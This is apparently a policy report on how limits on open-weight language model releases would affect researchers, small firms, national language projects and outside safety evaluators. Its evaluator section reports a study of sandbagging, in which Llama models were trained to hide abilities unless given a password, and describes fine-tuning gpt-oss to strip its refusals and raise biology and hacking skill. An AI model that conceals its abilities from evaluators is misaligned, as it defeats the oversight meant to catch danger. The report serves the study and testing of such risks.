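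The other experiment is about how a language model arrives at its next word. A model passes text through a stack of layers, and between layers it holds a list of numbers, x, for each position in the text. Multiplying x by one of the model's weight matrices gives a score for every word in its vocabulary, so a researcher can read x at any layer as a provisional guess. Part of each layer, called the feed-forward network, then revises the guess by addition:

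new x = x + m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Each v is a fixed list of numbers stored in the weights. Each m is a single number that the model computes from the text, and it sets how strongly its v counts. Because every v has the same length as x, a researcher can also turn a v into word scores and see which words it makes more likely.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) found that a single value vector in a feed-forward layer often promoted words with a recognisable theme. They used this to cut the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost half. They also found that the model could often stop before its last layer, which saved 20% of the computation on average.

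This experiment could not have been done through an API, because its first step is to read the v lists, which are weights. Steering the model by changing its calculation partway through also requires access to the weights, and no amount of prompting could have replaced that access. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and falls far below every size or compute threshold that governments have adopted or proposed.

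### Repeating an experiment

A developer can make published results about a closed model impossible to check by withdrawing the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a study that compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers found differences of up to 60% in how well the versions could tell whether a number is prime. Both versions of GPT-3.5 are now unavailable, so someone who suspects a mistake in the prompts can reread the published answers but can't rerun the GPT-3.5 tests.

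Developers could reduce the problem by letting researchers select an exact version of a model, promising to keep it available, and giving some assurance that it hasn't changed. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no developer that did all three. Even with these measures, researchers wouldn't know exactly what they were testing. A chatbot may add hidden instructions to the user's question, search the web or filter the answer, and an outsider can't separate these effects from those of the model.

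How much a researcher needs the weights depends on what they want to claim. A closed model is enough to show that something is possible, or to produce an answer that others can verify, such as a proof. Claims about how well a closed model performs, or which of two is better, are less reliable because they assume that the model will behave the same way next time. Michaelov and colleagues think that closed models can't support claims about internal mechanisms at all, and that even open weights sometimes aren't enough without the training data.

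Even with a downloaded model, an experiment can come out differently on different chips or software. Hosting sites also remove files, so careful researchers keep their own copies. A limit on new releases wouldn't affect the copies researchers already have, and they could go on repeating old experiments indefinitely. But as those models aged, researchers who wanted something up to date would have to use closed models, and more of their results would be impossible to check.

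People who use models as tools have a similar problem. *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025) considers using one in the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national assessment of UK university research. Anyone planning this needs to know in advance that the model will still be available and working, which favours a downloaded one.

### From use to loss

CSET's count understates the possible loss in one way, because it leaves out researchers who only prompted an open-weight model. In principle they could have used an API, but some had good reasons not to. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) used Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B instead of paid cloud models because the study required a model to read a very large volume of text. Without open weights, the researchers would have had to find more money or have the models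 read less text.

Other features of the sample exaggerate the dependence on weights. The CSET team read the most cited papers, which are more likely to present an influential new method than a routine application. They also found papers by looking for a model's name in the title or abstract. The papers they missed seem likely to have used models differently, though the team sees no reason to think so. An engineer who has compressed Llama 3 will almost certainly say so in the abstract, but a biologist who used it to sort articles may mention it only in the methods section. The shares for compression and modification are probably too high for science as a whole.

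A broader count supports this. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined how more than 500,000 papers used 1,629 AI models of all kinds, including image-recognition models. It found that 78% of the models scientists adopted were open. Scientists customised open models in 40% of cases and closed models in 18%. In the other 60% of open-model cases, they used the model as it came, and some of them could presumably have used a closed one instead.

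*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) identified 157,446 papers that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026. In the first half of 2026, 44% of the papers that relied on a single family of models used an open-weight one, and the rest used a closed one. Among papers that used several families, often to compare them, 87% included an open-weight family. These figures include papers that only prompted a model, so they measure how often researchers chose open weights, whether or not they needed them.

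The loss also depends on whose models a limit covers. Chinese families, mainly Alibaba's Qwen, accounted for about 60% of the open-weight use in Dunivin's single-family papers, while the shares of Llama and Mistral had fallen since 2025. Much of the use of Chinese models came from researchers at Chinese institutions. After adjusting for differences such as research field, Dunivin estimated that 37% of their single-family papers in 2026 used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9% of papers with no visible link to China. Among the papers with no such link, twice as many used a non-Chinese open-weight model as a Chinese one. An American ban on using Chinese models would therefore leave many American researchers with the models they already use, whereas a Chinese restriction on release could affect researchers in both countries.

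### Does research need the largest open models?

Most of the limits now in force or under discussion apply to very large or very capable models, while most of the models in the CSET sample had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. By the usual approximation for training computation, a developer would have to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 24 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and on ten times as many to reach the 10^26 used in California and in China's draft. A heavily trained model at the top of the range could therefore fall under the EU's rules. China's proposed limit of two trillion parameters is almost 30 times the top of the range.

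The models used across science as a whole are even smaller. Trišović and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the models scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters. The models scientists used were also typically at least three years old when the research was published. By 2024, scientists across all fields combined had used models with more than 100 billion parameters, open or closed, fewer than 10,000 times. Most of the recorded use was of image-recognition models, which can be quite small, and the data end before many of today's large open-weight models appeared.

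Researchers sometimes use small models because they lack the hardware to run larger ones. A single high-end GPU costing tens of thousands of dollars can run a model with 13 to 70 billion parameters, according to *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), and larger models need several. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of its 2024 report on open weights, noted that leading universities had only hundreds of such chips when Meta expected to own 350,000. It warned that a shortage of computing power might limit how much research benefited from open weights. The researchers in the biomedical classification study said they stopped at 70 billion parameters because they lacked computing power. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) used mostly medium-sized models because the researchers doubted that research funders could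 run the full version of DeepSeek.

Research on model internals shows the same pattern. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 papers and recorded the largest open-weight model each one studied. Of the papers published since February 2023, 61% used models that scored below 40% on a standard multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, even though much better open-weight models were available. A ban on the largest models would not have affected most of these researchers, because they weren't using them.

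More researchers could study large models if the models become easier to use. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built a shared service that can run Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, and lets many researchers experiment on the model's internals without each needing a cluster of GPUs. Whoever runs such a service still needs the weights. If such services bring in more researchers, counting only today's users would understate how much research a limit on releasing weights would affect.

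It is less clear how much scientists would gain from larger models. Trišović and colleagues found that papers using a model ten times larger received about 1.2 times the citations, after accounting for field and year. They call this evidence suggestive. Laboratories that can afford bigger models can also afford other things that make papers successful, which may explain part of the difference. For some tasks a bigger model adds little. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) found that the largest models weren't necessary for judging the quality of published papers. A 12-billion-parameter model did reasonably well, a 4-billion-parameter model worked in some fields, and a 1-billion-parameter model was too small.

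Some recent work did use very large open-weight models. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) tested models of several sizes on medical reports, including three with more than 150 billion parameters. Dunivin's figures give a rough idea of how common this is. Moonshot's Kimi, whose leading models are too big for most laboratories to run, was the only model family used in just 19 of about 16,000 single-family papers from the first half of 2026. It appeared in 1,382 of the 29,000 papers that used several families. Researchers seem to test the largest open models much more often than they rely on them. The true numbers may be higher because papers take months to write and publish, though a few of the Kimi papers may concern smaller models.

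The two large counts don't show how much research in 2025 and 2026 needed the biggest open models. Dunivin counted model families rather than sizes, and a family such as DeepSeek includes versions small enough to run on one GPU. Trišović and colleagues recorded sizes, but their count stopped in 2024. Both counted the models researchers used, so they don't show whether smaller ones would have worked.

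Some questions, though, can't be answered with a smaller model. To learn whether a finding about GPT-2's internals holds in a model hundreds of times larger, researchers have to examine the larger model's internals. They also need large models to study abilities that appear only in the most capable ones, to work out how to compress a very large model, and to run outside safety tests of what the best open models can do. A limit on the largest releases would affect few projects of this kind, but the affected projects would have no substitute for the models they need.

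Everyone else depends more on small models continuing to improve. In the chemistry study, Mistral's model translated 70% of the chemical names correctly and Llama 2 translated 47%, though the two were about the same size and received identical training. A rule that stopped developers from releasing better small models, as China's proposed ranking test might, would hurt far more researchers than a rule that covered only the largest models.

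Small models also get some of their quality from large ones, because developers often train them by distillation. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues mention Yi-34B and Qwen 2 72B as examples. A developer that couldn't publish its largest model could still distil it privately and release the smaller version. Outside researchers couldn't use the large model's internal calculations to distil it themselves, so they would be limited to the small models the developer chose to produce.

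## What do small developers lose, and what do they use instead?

A small firm wants a model that does a task well enough at a price it can afford, and it rarely needs to examine the model's internals. It can therefore replace an open-weight model more easily than most of the researchers in the CSET sample could. What it would lose under a limit on open releases depends mostly on why it chose open weights.

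### Why small organisations choose open weights

For many firms the reason is cost. 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, cites a June 2026 estimate by the bank UBS that about 60% of companies had limited their AI spending in some way. A common method is routing, in which software sends difficult requests to an expensive model and the rest to a cheap one, sometimes a Chinese open-weight model. A firm can do this without downloading the model by paying a company that hosts it.

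Other organisations want to keep their data on their own systems. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a think tank's submission to the European Commission, recommends open-weight models for healthcare diagnostics, public administration and security monitoring, because European institutions could run them without sending sensitive records to foreign cloud companies. Running a model locally also avoids the delay of contacting a distant server. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, which must react quickly and keep working when the connection fails.

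A hospital that has tested a model on its own records may also want a copy that no provider can update, so that it doesn't have to repeat the tests.

An API is a good substitute for some of these users but useless to others. A buyer who cares only about price can switch to another hosted model fairly quickly. A hospital that is not allowed to send records elsewhere must use a different or older open-weight model, or drop the project.

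Platform data rarely separate small organisations from large ones, so it is hard to say how many small ones fall into each group. On Vercel, a service that hosts websites and applications, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026, according to 龙, who also notes that half of the Fortune 500 deploy models through Hugging Face. In Europe, only 17% of small and medium-sized firms use AI, compared with 55% of enterprises, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Most small and medium-sized European firms therefore have no AI tool to lose yet, and a limit would mainly affect what they could adopt later.

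### How large the price gap is

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs $50, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), an account of Hugging Face's autumn report. GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 in one test that asked models to design a web page in a single attempt.

That comparison overstates the open model's advantage, since few small firms need Fable 5 for most of their work. The table adds two cheaper Claude tiers, with prices from 龙, and shows the monthly bill for a firm that generates 200 million output tokens.

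| Model | Price per million output tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $4.40 | $880 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $5 | $1,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | $25 | $5,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | $10,000 |

If Haiku is good enough for the firm's work, losing GLM-5.2 costs the firm $120 a month. If the firm needs a model as strong as GLM-5.2, the closest match in the table is probably Opus, since AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 on short security tasks. The bill then rises to nearly six times what it was. The real ratio could be higher or lower, because these prices leave out input tokens and some models use more tokens than others on the same task.

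Some open models offer a smaller discount. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, puts the cost of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at roughly half that of Opus 4.8 and a third that of Fable 5.

A firm that buys hardware to run a downloaded model saves less than it might expect from the price per token. If it spent $30,000 on a GPU to replace the $1,000 monthly Haiku bill, it would need 30 months to recover the money, not counting electricity and staff. Brookings argues that open models can be much cheaper in the long run than continually paying a closed provider, which is plausible for a heavy user but doubtful for this firm. A small firm that cares only about price will usually do better renting an open-weight model from a host.

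Anyone with a model's weights can sell access to it, so hosts compete on price, and closed providers have to compete with them. Blocking new open releases would probably weaken that competition and raise costs even for firms that never used an open model, though the size of the effect is unknown.

### Whose models people build on

Hugging Face counts each model's downloads and derivatives (new models made by fine-tuning or converting it). *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used these counts to follow about 1,500 of the main open language models. The table groups downloads by where the developer is headquartered.

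| Region | Total by March 2025 | Total by March 2026 | Share of the year's new downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 62% |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 32% |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 6% |

American models added 546 million downloads to their running total in that year, three times as many as in the previous sixteen months. They lost share because Chinese models grew much faster.

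Most of the Chinese growth came from Alibaba's Qwen. In the first seven months of 2026, Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion downloads for Qwen, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion, but its figure includes other platforms, and reports differ on the period it covers. Fortune (2026) describes it as six months of downloads, while eWeek describes it as a cumulative total.

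Alibaba says people have made more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen. Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models in August 2026, in a passage quoted by Constellation Research. The passage implies about 32,000 for Llama.

Estimates of China's share vary widely. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports a Stanford analysis, which found that Chinese developers had 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers had 15.8%. Hugging Face's figure for China in spring 2026 was 41%, and Lambert and Brand's totals give 56%. Part of the difference is growth over time. The rest probably comes from what each study counts, since Lambert and Brand exclude models that don't produce text, such as image generators, and most models from individuals.

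Hugging Face (2026) found that developers with no company affiliation accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. Many of them compress or convert a large developer's model so that it runs on an ordinary computer. When a large developer withholds its weights, these individuals have nothing to convert, and the small users who depend on their versions go without.

Download counts are a crude measure of use. Automated test systems repeatedly download the same small model, while a company that downloads a model once can serve it to thousands of customers. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems but find that other usage data show the same trends.

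### What happened when Meta closed its flagship

Meta launched Muse Spark without weights in April 2026, but this isn't a good test of substitution because many developers had already stopped relying on Llama. Lambert and Brand found that Llama's share of new derivatives fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11% by February 2026, while Qwen's rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69%.

Customers of hosted models left Llama fastest. On OpenRouter, Llama's share of tokens processed by open models dropped from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, after the release of Llama 4 that April. OpenRouter supplied data only on the ten most-used open models each month, so zero means no Llama model made the list. These customers could switch by changing a line or two of code, and they switched long before Meta gave them any reason to worry about supply.

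People who downloaded Llama were slower to switch to other models. Llama's cumulative downloads rose from about 324 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026, when its newest version was almost a year old. In May 2026, an 8-billion-parameter Llama from July 2024 still had the most lifetime downloads of any model its size. Lifetime counts favour older models, and automated systems account for some of the downloads. Even so, many users seem content to keep using an old model for a long time.

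The months after April 2026 are less well documented. Meta's 227 million downloads from January to July average about 32 million a month, compared with about 25 million for Llama over the previous autumn and winter. The two counts use different methods, and the later one combines months before and after the closure, so downloads could have fallen after the closure without the average showing it. People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day through July, and the total had passed 170,000 by Hugging Face's autumn report. Dunivin found that Llama's share of papers using a single model family fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in the first half of 2026, while Qwen's reached 22.0% and open-weight use overall kept rising.

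So open-weight use seems to have moved from one developer to another without shrinking. The evidence is weaker for individual users, because total use was growing so quickly that it could hide many abandoned projects, and download counts don't show when a firm gives up.

### National language models

Many governments want a model that works well in their own language, and the cheapest way to get one is usually to continue training an open-weight model on local text. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) analysed an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, compiled for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Fifty of the projects develop language models, and 40 of them disclose how. Of those 40, 17 train a model from scratch, 19 adapt an existing one, and four do both.

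Llama was the most common base as of January 2026, with 14 of the 36 disclosed uses. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, Taiwan's TAIDE, Greece's Krikri and Chile's Latam-GPT all used it. Mistral's models had seven uses, including Bulgaria's BgGPT and Poland's PLLuM. Google's Gemma had six and Qwen had five.

Most of these projects aim to publish a model of their own, so an API is a poor substitute for open weights. By Chavez's count, 43 of the 50 have released weights or announced that they will.

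Because Muse Spark is closed, Krikri's developers lose a better Llama to build their next version on, though the current version is still as good at Greek as it was. The developers could move to Gemma or Qwen and reuse the Greek text they have collected, but they would have to repeat the training and testing on the new base.

Some governments had begun to change suppliers before Meta closed its flagship model. Only one project, Singapore's SEA-LION, used Qwen before 2025. Four more followed in 2025, one a quarter: two in Thailand, one in Uganda, and K2-Think in the United Arab Emirates. No project announced after PLLuM in February 2025 used a Mistral model, and more European projects, such as Switzerland's Apertus and Spain's ALIA, trained their own models from scratch. The numbers are so small that one or two new projects could reverse either trend.

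Training a model from scratch protects a country from a foreign developer's change of mind, but it takes computing power that many governments don't have. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the EU has about 5% to 6% of the world's AI computing capacity, while the United States has roughly 75%. A country with much less than the EU has little choice but to adapt someone else's model or pay for a service.

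Clubic's *La nouvelle route de la soie ?* says that users in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America turn to Chinese open models partly because American services require a credit card, a subscription and a connection to servers in the United States, and because American export restrictions exclude some countries. It gives no figures for how often these obstacles determine which model users choose. Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* notes that Alibaba also sells access to Qwen through its own cloud in Southeast Asia and Africa. Some customers there depend on Alibaba's servers and would have to find another host if it withdrew.

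### If China and the United States both impose limits

Developers who stopped using Llama could switch to Qwen. Finding a replacement would be harder if China restricted its best new releases while American developers kept theirs closed, or while Washington barred businesses from using Chinese models. The table shows the available alternatives, using Lambert and Brand's count of lifetime downloads as of May 23, 2026.

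| Parameters | Most downloaded Chinese model | Most downloaded model from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B (108 million) | Gemma 3 1B (36.5 million) |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B (206.8 million) | Llama 3.2 1B (68.6 million) |
| 7–9 billion | Qwen2.5-7B (133.8 million) | Llama 3.1 8B (152.4 million) |
| 10–50 billion | Qwen2.5-14B (37.6 million) | gpt-oss-20b (68.3 million) |
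| 50–100 billion | Qwen3-Next-80B (15.3 million) | Llama 3.1 70B (21.6 million) |
| 100–250 billion | Qwen3-235B (4.4 million) | gpt-oss-120b (37.8 million) |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 (24.8 million) | Llama 3.1 405B (20.6 million) |

Chinese models have a widely used alternative at each of the seven sizes, and at four of them the alternative is ahead. But four of the seven alternatives are Llama models from 2024, and Meta has since turned to its Muse series. A firm that fell back on the Llama models would get a working model, but one that fell further behind each month.

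Newer large models from outside China are scarce. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, Chinese developers released an original open model with at least 754 billion parameters in every month from January to July 2026. In five of those months, the largest original American release had fewer than 130 billion. The exceptions were NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, with 952 billion.

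American companies published other models with more than 100 billion parameters, but most were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones. These would be doubtful substitutes, because a ban on Chinese models might cover them, and if China restricted releases, their makers would have no new models to adapt.

Quality is harder to compare than size. In 2025, before Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra came out, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories outranked the best open American model on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, according to the Stanford analysis that The Decoder reported. RedMonk still treats those two models as rare exceptions to Chinese leadership in 2026. Mistral, the main European alternative, trails the leading American and Chinese systems by 6 to 12 months and costs more per token, according to the Centre for Future Generations.

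RedMonk found that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often take a hundred days or more, if they publish them at all.

The supply of open models could recover. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that NVIDIA formed a coalition in March 2026 with Mistral, Perplexity, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab to develop leading open models. NVIDIA's chip sales give it a reason to keep funding these models.

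The two countries' limits would also affect different people. An American ban on business use would make American firms give up the Chinese models they already run. A firm in India could keep those models and would lose only the new releases that China held back. China's limits might still affect the models it already uses if it rents them. Shivam cites an analyst who expects China's compliance requirements to delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud providers.

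### How many small developers a threshold would reach

Many small developers would barely notice a limit on the largest models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Hugging Face's August figures cover more kinds of model. In those figures, 华尔街见闻 reports, models under 1 billion parameters made up 83% of all-time downloads where the size was known, and those over 100 billion made up only 1%.

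Models this small fall far below every numerical threshold. They also often come with less restrictive licences. Alibaba published the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 under a standard open-source licence but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version, according to RedMonk.

China's proposed ranking test could still apply to a popular small model. 凤凰网 reports that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen gained more than 13,000 likes in its first month, the fastest rise in popularity that Hugging Face had recorded. An equally popular successor could need a licence.

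Download counts also understate how much small firms use large models through hosts. On OpenRouter, two DeepSeek models processed up to 75.6% of the tokens that went to leading open models in June 2025, and one of them, R1, has 671 billion parameters. A start-up might run nothing bigger than an 8-billion-parameter model on its own machines and still send its hardest requests to R1. But R1 is well below China's parameter limit, so the limit would affect only firms that depend on much larger models, such as Kimi K3.

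### Open weights and the power of large firms

Open weights reduce dependence on large firms less than their supporters sometimes suggest. The Centre for Future Generations argues that leading providers increasingly compete on the services around the model, such as reliable hosting and help with legal compliance. An organisation that downloads the weights has to build these services itself or assemble them from other suppliers. The think tank also warns that Europe would only exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically, and expects closed models to remain better for many purposes.

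On Hugging Face, 1.5% of models account for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, according to 华尔街见闻. The site therefore offers far fewer real substitutes than its total of three million models. NVIDIA and AMD published the most new models in 2026, many of which they adapted to their own chips.

Small users also depend on large companies' willingness to give away models that are expensive to build. RedMonk quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, as saying of such models, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn’t give it away."

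Still, depending on a supplier is safer when users already have copies of its model. Alibaba can decline to publish the next Qwen, but it can't take back those copies. A clinic that uses a model to summarise notes might manage with its current copy for years, while a start-up could be in trouble within months if its rivals pay for the newest closed models.

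## What do outside safety evaluators lose?

Safety evaluators who lose an open-weight model usually can't switch to another, as a firm often can, because testing Qwen reveals little about whether Kimi would help someone make a weapon. Outside evaluators test models for such dangers without working for the developer. Some work for government bodies such as AISI and CAISI, others for non-profit groups, companies or universities. How much they would lose from a limit on release depends on how much access the developer would still give them.

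### What each level of access can show

An evaluator with the least access sends prompts and reads the answers. One dangerous answer shows that the model can give it. A refusal or a wrong answer proves much less, because the evaluator may have asked badly, or a filter may have blocked an answer the model could give. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can help by turning off the filters, showing the model's written reasoning or supplying a version that doesn't refuse. Even then, nobody can try every prompt, and prompting is unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger.

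An API can also let evaluators fine-tune the model or see some of the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses, and the probabilities make rare behaviour easier to measure. If a model picks the dangerous option in a multiple-choice question once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator who sees only the answers needs thousands of attempts to estimate that rate, while one who sees the probabilities can often read it directly.

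With the full weights, evaluators can change the model in any way their resources allow. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists ways people might modify a published model, including fine-tuning it, compressing it and merging it with another model, and calls for worst-case tests that cover all of them. Evaluators who have only a fine-tuning API can usually fine-tune the model but can't compress it or merge it.

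| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | That the model can do something dangerous, or that a safeguard fails | Whether the model lacks an ability or has a hidden trigger |
| Fine-tuning or partial readings through an API | What extra training brings out, and how likely rare answers are | What happens after changes that the API doesn't offer |
| Full weights | How the model behaves after any change the evaluator can afford | Whether someone else will find a more effective change |

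None of these levels lets evaluators prove that a model is safe. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

Deep access also doesn't strictly require a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that an API could let evaluators read all of a model's internal calculations and train it in unusual ways while the weights stayed on the developer's servers. But downloading a model makes evaluators independent of the developer, so they can take as long as they need. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week with each model before release, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business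 days as appropriate for most evaluations.

### Models that hide what they can do

A model might do badly on a safety test even though it has the ability the test is looking for. Researchers call this sandbagging when the model conceals its ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether evaluators could catch it.

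One team prepared five models. Two of them, both made from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, sandbagged, doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three didn't sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might mislead an investigator. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models. Its members could prompt the models and examine their internal calculations, but couldn't train them. They classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three that didn't sandbag.

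They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Random guessing would have got two or three right on average.

Despite that score, the training was useful. A single correct example from the relevant test was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. It also improved some of the honest models, so the team still struggled to tell the honest and sandbagging models apart. But an evaluator assessing how dangerous a model is needs to know what it can do more than whether it was hiding the ability. Training on other kinds of test didn't work, so the evaluator needs at least one correct example from the relevant test.

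A fine-tuning API could in principle have supported the most useful method in this exercise, if the developer allowed training on dangerous material. But to prepare the exercise, the first team had to build hidden behaviour into a model. An employee of a closed developer could do that privately, whereas most academics would need open weights. Taylor and colleagues also published some of their models so that others could try new detection methods on them.

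The exercise had only one team of investigators, so it can't show how often evaluators would succeed in general. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model with a password may be easier to unlock than one that learned to sandbag by itself.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

One biology test shows why OpenAI trained gpt-oss for misuse before publishing it. The version OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, the model scored above OpenAI's estimate of about 20% for human experts.

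In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing time but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models (about 120 billion parameters) with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for producing the desired results. Rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero without much loss of ability.

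They also tried to make the model better at biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to search the web and to answer questions from specialist datasets, some of them private. For hacking, they gave it 264 puzzles from "capture the flag" competitions, in which players break into a practice system to find hidden text.

The biology version beat o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on these and three to five points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

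The hacking version barely improved and still scored below o3 on every test. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably alert the owner of a live system.

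OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss was also below the threshold.

Wallace and colleagues probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what other open models already offered, because they trained it for misuse but didn't do the same with DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models. They may still have underestimated its absolute danger, because they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and their hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

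### What outsiders could repeat

Once OpenAI had published the weights, anyone could try to train gpt-oss for the same purposes. Several of the biology datasets were public, the hacking puzzles came from public competitions, and people could download the open models OpenAI had used for comparison. OpenAI withheld the versions it had trained for misuse, its private data and its training software. It had good reason to withhold the trained versions, since releasing them would save an attacker most of the work. But without the withheld material, outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's scores exactly.

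Outside evaluators can still try to beat OpenAI's scores. A university team would learn little from a lower score, because it might have had less money or skill. A higher score would show that OpenAI had underestimated the worst case. That finding would come too late to stop the release, but it could change how OpenAI tests its next open model. Before the release, outsiders had to depend on OpenAI, as they do with a closed model. SecureBio, for example, could take part because OpenAI worked with it.

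Other open-weight developers have reported much less. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) checked the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation. The table shows how many of the ten mentioned each kind of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Families that mentioned it |
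|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Testing the model after deliberate tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing copies and modified versions | 0 of 10 |

Some developers may have done these things without reporting them. But for the other nine families, published evidence of what happens after tampering comes mostly from outsiders, who can run the tests because they can download the weights. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models this way and found that current defences largely failed.

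Published weights also let people start work without an institution behind them. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's filtered service with the published weights running unfiltered on another company's servers. It appeared on August 10, two weeks after Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing the weights. But Agarwal left the model's reasoning mode on in one set-up and off in the other, so a difference between them can't be attributed to the filter alone. Open access allows more tests, including some with weak designs, which other people can rerun and correct.

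### Could limits slow the work that would make release safer?

Governments want to limit open releases partly because the safeguards on open models are weak. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues noted that training on fewer than 100 examples could reverse the effects of some methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Researchers who want to build stronger safeguards have to attack them, which means changing the weights of a capable model. A strict limit on open releases could therefore slow research into safeguards that might make the limit unnecessary.

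This argument follows from several of the 16 unsolved problems that Casper and colleagues describe, though they don't make it themselves. One problem is whether larger models need more thorough filtering of their training data because they can learn a subject from less material, which results on small models can't settle. Filtering has also had mixed results. Some teams greatly reduced what their models knew about dangerous biology. But when OpenAI roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets to train gpt-oss, the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. Halving a dataset is much milder than removing it, so this may show only that OpenAI filtered too little.

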